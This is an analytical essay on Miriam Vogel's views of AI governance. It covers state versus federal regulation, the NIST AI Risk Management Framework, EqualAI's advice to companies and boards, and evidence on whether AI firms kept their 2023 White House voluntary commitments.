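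Vogel has had plenty of occasions to say whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The Senate's vote against the moratorium in July 2025 did not settle the question, and Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees persistent pressure to move power over AI from the states to Washington. Jung reports that in November 2025 President Trump demanded one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Vogel gave an interview in Washington that month, in which she called governance "an accelerant for innovation". The published summary, Washington AI Network's *Miriam Vogel Discusses New Book 'Governing the Machine'* (2025), covers lawsuits, consumer trust, layoffs and competition with China but does not mention preemption.

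Vogel's comparison of AI regulation to speed limits, airbag requirements and air traffic rules doesn't show whether she would accept 50 different state AI laws, because she was explaining why regulation can build trust, not how to divide power between Congress and the states. The speed limit example could suggest that she would, since states set their own limits and she seemed untroubled by the variation. But airbag requirements and air traffic rules are federal, and she also remarked in that interview that AI crosses borders while laws generally stop at them, which suggests she might not.

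Her requests to Congress also don't settle whether she wants federal law to preempt state AI laws, since Congress could mandate audits with or without preemption. Beier and MacCarthy, by contrast, would override state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity but leave states in charge of consumer protection, local data privacy and tort law.

Vogel has not drawn any such line or stated a position on preemption in her congressional testimony, the law journal article or the published interviews. She may have discussed the issue in *Governing the Machine* or on her podcast, EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, where she has had far more time to talk about AI policy than in a House hearing or a short press interview.

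## How far does she rely on voluntary standards and company self-governance?

Most of what Vogel advises companies to do is voluntary, and her usual starting point is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). But she doesn't count on goodwill alone, because she expects companies that govern AI badly to end up in court. On the Council on Foreign Relations' panel *The Rules of AI* (2025), she said that people were watching the state houses, but "we need to be looking at the courthouses."

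### A framework nobody has to follow

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also created NAIAC, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023. Companies are free to ignore the framework. NIST is not a regulator, as its official Elham Tabassi told Congress later that year in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI loan software would govern by deciding who answers for it and what rules staff must follow. It would map by working out what the software is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. It would then measure those risks, for instance by comparing approval rates for different groups, and manage them by fixing the software, restricting its use or withdrawing it. The framework doesn't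 define an acceptable level of risk, so the bank would set its own limits.

Vogel likes its broad support and its practicality. In 2023 she told Washington AI Network that she had seen few government documents praised by so many different groups. The next year she told Pondering AI that it starts by asking whether AI is the right solution to a problem, a step that a company keen to buy software might skip. EqualAI based its own impact assessment tool on it. By late 2025 she was also warning a Council on Foreign Relations audience that a company's principles and frameworks "cannot live as a PDF".

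The framework has remained in place since the change of administration, but NIST is rewriting it. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The last matters most for Vogel, who came to AI through work on bias. The 2023 text describes trustworthy AI as fair, with "harmful biases managed". NIST could keep the advice on bias and remove only the diversity language, but it has not yet published the new version.

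NIST is still developing the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The framework has kept its name, although President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to say "superintelligence" instead of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework.

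States can give a voluntary framework some legal weight. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) cites California's SB 53, which requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they incorporate standards such as NIST's. The law does not require them to follow NIST. The playbook's other example was the Colorado AI Act, which the state replaced with a narrower law later in 2026.

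### What she tells companies to do

In her 2021 testimony, Vogel presented EqualAI's framework of five "pillars". Under it, companies should help a wider range of people enter computing, and check their own hiring and promotion for bias. They should look for gaps in the data behind an AI system and test the system routinely. Before release, they should have it tested by and for people the design team or the data left out.

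Her advice on testing was the most specific. A company should decide which biases to look for, at what stages and how often, then record the results and name one person who is ultimately responsible. It should keep testing because a system that learns from new data can pick up new biases.

She also wanted companies to ask of their data, "For whom could this system fail?" In the 2023 interview she gave the example of a doctor using AI to screen for cancer. The software has an impressive success rate, but the doctor doesn't know that the figure comes mostly from white men, and wrongly tells a patient outside that group that there is no sign of cancer. Careful documentation could prevent this, because neither the doctor nor the hospital can answer Vogel's question unless the developer records who was tested.

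Many companies would struggle even to list the AI they use. Vogel said in the Pondering AI interview that when companies tell her they don't use any, she sends them to their human resources teams, and "100% of the time" they find that they do. At the Council on Foreign Relations, she cited a survey by Littler, an employment law firm, in which about 82% of human resources chiefs said their systems used AI, but only 69% of chief executives and 48% of general counsels knew about it. A general counsel who doesn't know about the software is probably not checking it against discrimination law.

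*Governing the Machine*, which Vogel wrote with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha, is a longer guide for business leaders. Three of its chapters cover existing law, and it also sorts people's fears about AI into nine categories. Vogel told Tech Brew that companies should treat such fears as reasonable and discuss them openly. A company that wants its staff to use AI could learn more from discussing these fears with them than from another list of principles.

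EqualAI's playbook for boards of directors, published in January 2026 with contributions from the law firm WilmerHale, turns the advice into four steps. The board first finds out where the company uses AI, including unauthorised uses, and sorts those uses by risk. It then decides which committee or executive is in charge. Third, it checks that the company has written policies for each of the four NIST functions, such as policies on who can stop a launch and how to retire a system safely. Finally, it arranges training for directors and staff.

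The playbook is also an advertisement. Its "immediate action items" include joining EqualAI and enrolling in its Badge programme.

EqualAI was founded to address bias, but the playbook barely mentions it. In 2021, two of the five pillars were about involving more kinds of people in making AI, whereas the playbook includes diverse perspectives as one item in a long list of policies.

### Why would a company bother?

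Vogel appeals mainly to companies' self-interest. She told Pondering AI that good governance helps a company keep employees, who want to work on something beneficial, and that a product tested on more kinds of people can sell to more of them. A harmful product can ruin a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. In 2023 she described a Nikon camera feature that mistook Asian people's eyes for closed ones, and said a company that makes such a mistake has "lost an entire continent" of customers.

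She has compared AI governance to cybersecurity since at least 2021. She told Congress that two decades earlier most companies had not realised they needed a plan to protect their networks, but now they widely accept that they do.

The comparison supports her warning against waiting, since a company can't build an inventory or recover missing test records in the week after it is sued. It is weaker on incentives. Even a selfish company has a reason to prevent a break-in, which usually hurts the company itself, but a biased hiring tool mostly hurts applicants, and the employer may never face consequences. Self-interest alone will therefore produce less AI governance than cybersecurity, unless regulators or plaintiffs supply the missing incentive.

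By early 2026 Vogel was presenting governance as a competitive advantage. She told the Partnership on AI that it would go from being seen as a compliance function to being "a necessary, competitive infrastructure", and that it would also be the best defence against growing litigation. Her example was a company that had named an owner for each AI system before deploying widely. When a competitor had a high-profile incident, the company could quickly reassure its board, investors and regulators. She did not name the company, and the incident was not its own, so the example is weak evidence that governance gives companies an advantage.

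Her emphasis has changed a great deal, but this seems to reflect a different audience more than a change in her views. She was speaking to Congress in 2021 and to boards in 2026, and in between she had already made much of the business case, with the Nikon story and the point about keeping staff. Even in 2021 she told Congress that inclusive AI was "not only the right thing to do" but necessary for a strong economy.

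She made her boldest business claim in November 2025, when she said she firmly believed that companies were getting poor returns on AI because too little governance left employees afraid to use it. That is plausible, but she offered no figures, and well-run companies may be better at both governance and AI.

### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated images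 and audio, and publish their models' limits.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

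Four weeks later, on 18 August, Tammy Haddad of the Washington AI Network asked Vogel about the commitments. "The voluntary commitments are in short a start," Vogel said, and she repeated that much more needed to happen. Her reservation was that they dealt largely with future, more powerful models, while AI was already helping to decide who got a job, a loan or the right diagnosis.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the administration's interest but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" (EPIC 2023). It wanted Congress and regulators to impose enforceable rules. Vogel did not discuss enforcement of the commitments in the August interview.

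Her argument about existing law may partly answer EPIC. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers, as it did when Everalbum allegedly kept photos it had promised to delete. A company that publicly promises to test its models and then doesn't might face a similar case. But the FTC would need to show that the company broke a specific promise, and many of the voluntary commitments were too vague for that.

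### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of whether companies kept the commitments. It used public evidence to score the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no tests. The average score was 53%, and the seven original signatories averaged 69%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Amazon, whose cloud business is a member of EqualAI, scored 67%, and Salesforce, which has an executive on EqualAI's board, scored 50%.

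A company could score low and still have kept its word, because the researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and the companies had not promised to publish most of the information they looked for. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, for example, but a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The average score of 34% on rewards for outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because such a scheme can't work if outsiders don't know about it.

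High scores can also mislead. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make any. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Wang and colleagues could not tell how far the commitments had changed companies' behaviour, partly, they say, because the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments.

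Companies have also weakened later promises. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), committed the company to pause or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. A later version no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic explained that change, but the researchers also found that some commitments had become vaguer or weaker without a clear reason in updates by xAI and Google DeepMind. They caution that a company's internal practice may differ from its published policy.

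At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on safety can lose ground to one that doesn't. It judges the labs' voluntary commitments to be failing on four of six measures of good governance and strained on the other two.

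EPIC was right that nobody could make the companies comply, but several did much of what they had promised. The commitments have also outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, since nobody cancelled them.

This evidence concerns companies that develop or sell AI, not deployers such as most of EqualAI's members. The survey figures in the board playbook are more useful for companies in general. In 2025, 62% of directors said their boards set aside time to discuss AI, up from 28% in 2023. But only 36% of boards had adopted a formal AI governance framework, and 23% had checked where their company was using AI. Most boards had not taken the playbook's first step nearly three years after NIST published its free guide.

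### Acting before the law is settled

Vogel comes closest to answering EPIC when she argues that companies can't wait for better rules. In the August 2023 interview, Haddad asked how a job applicant could know that an employer's AI was safe, and suggested a sticker like the Good Housekeeping seal on consumer products. "Eventually there will be seals," Vogel said, but "we don't have time to wait." In the meantime, she said, companies should adopt a framework, test their systems and tell the public what they have done.

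That is good advice for a company that wants to behave well, but it doesn't address EPIC's concern about companies that don't. Vogel relies on liability to deal with those companies, and her 2021 request for mandatory auditable AI suggests that she did not think voluntary action was enough for the most important decisions.

She came closer to EPIC's concern in 2024, when the Pondering AI host worried that disclosure could become as useless as the terms and conditions nobody reads. Vogel agreed and said that a label on an AI system needs "meaningful standards" behind it. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the White House commitments. One commitment was to protect children, and the researchers credited Meta for working with child-safety groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They recommend precise promises, with evidence that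 outsiders can verify.

A seal would need the same. EqualAI's Badge certifies executives, not AI systems, so a job applicant can't learn from it whether the software that ranked them is fair. And if companies help write the standard they later have to meet, as EqualAI's top-tier members may do with its certification, applicants will have good reason to ask who else checked it.
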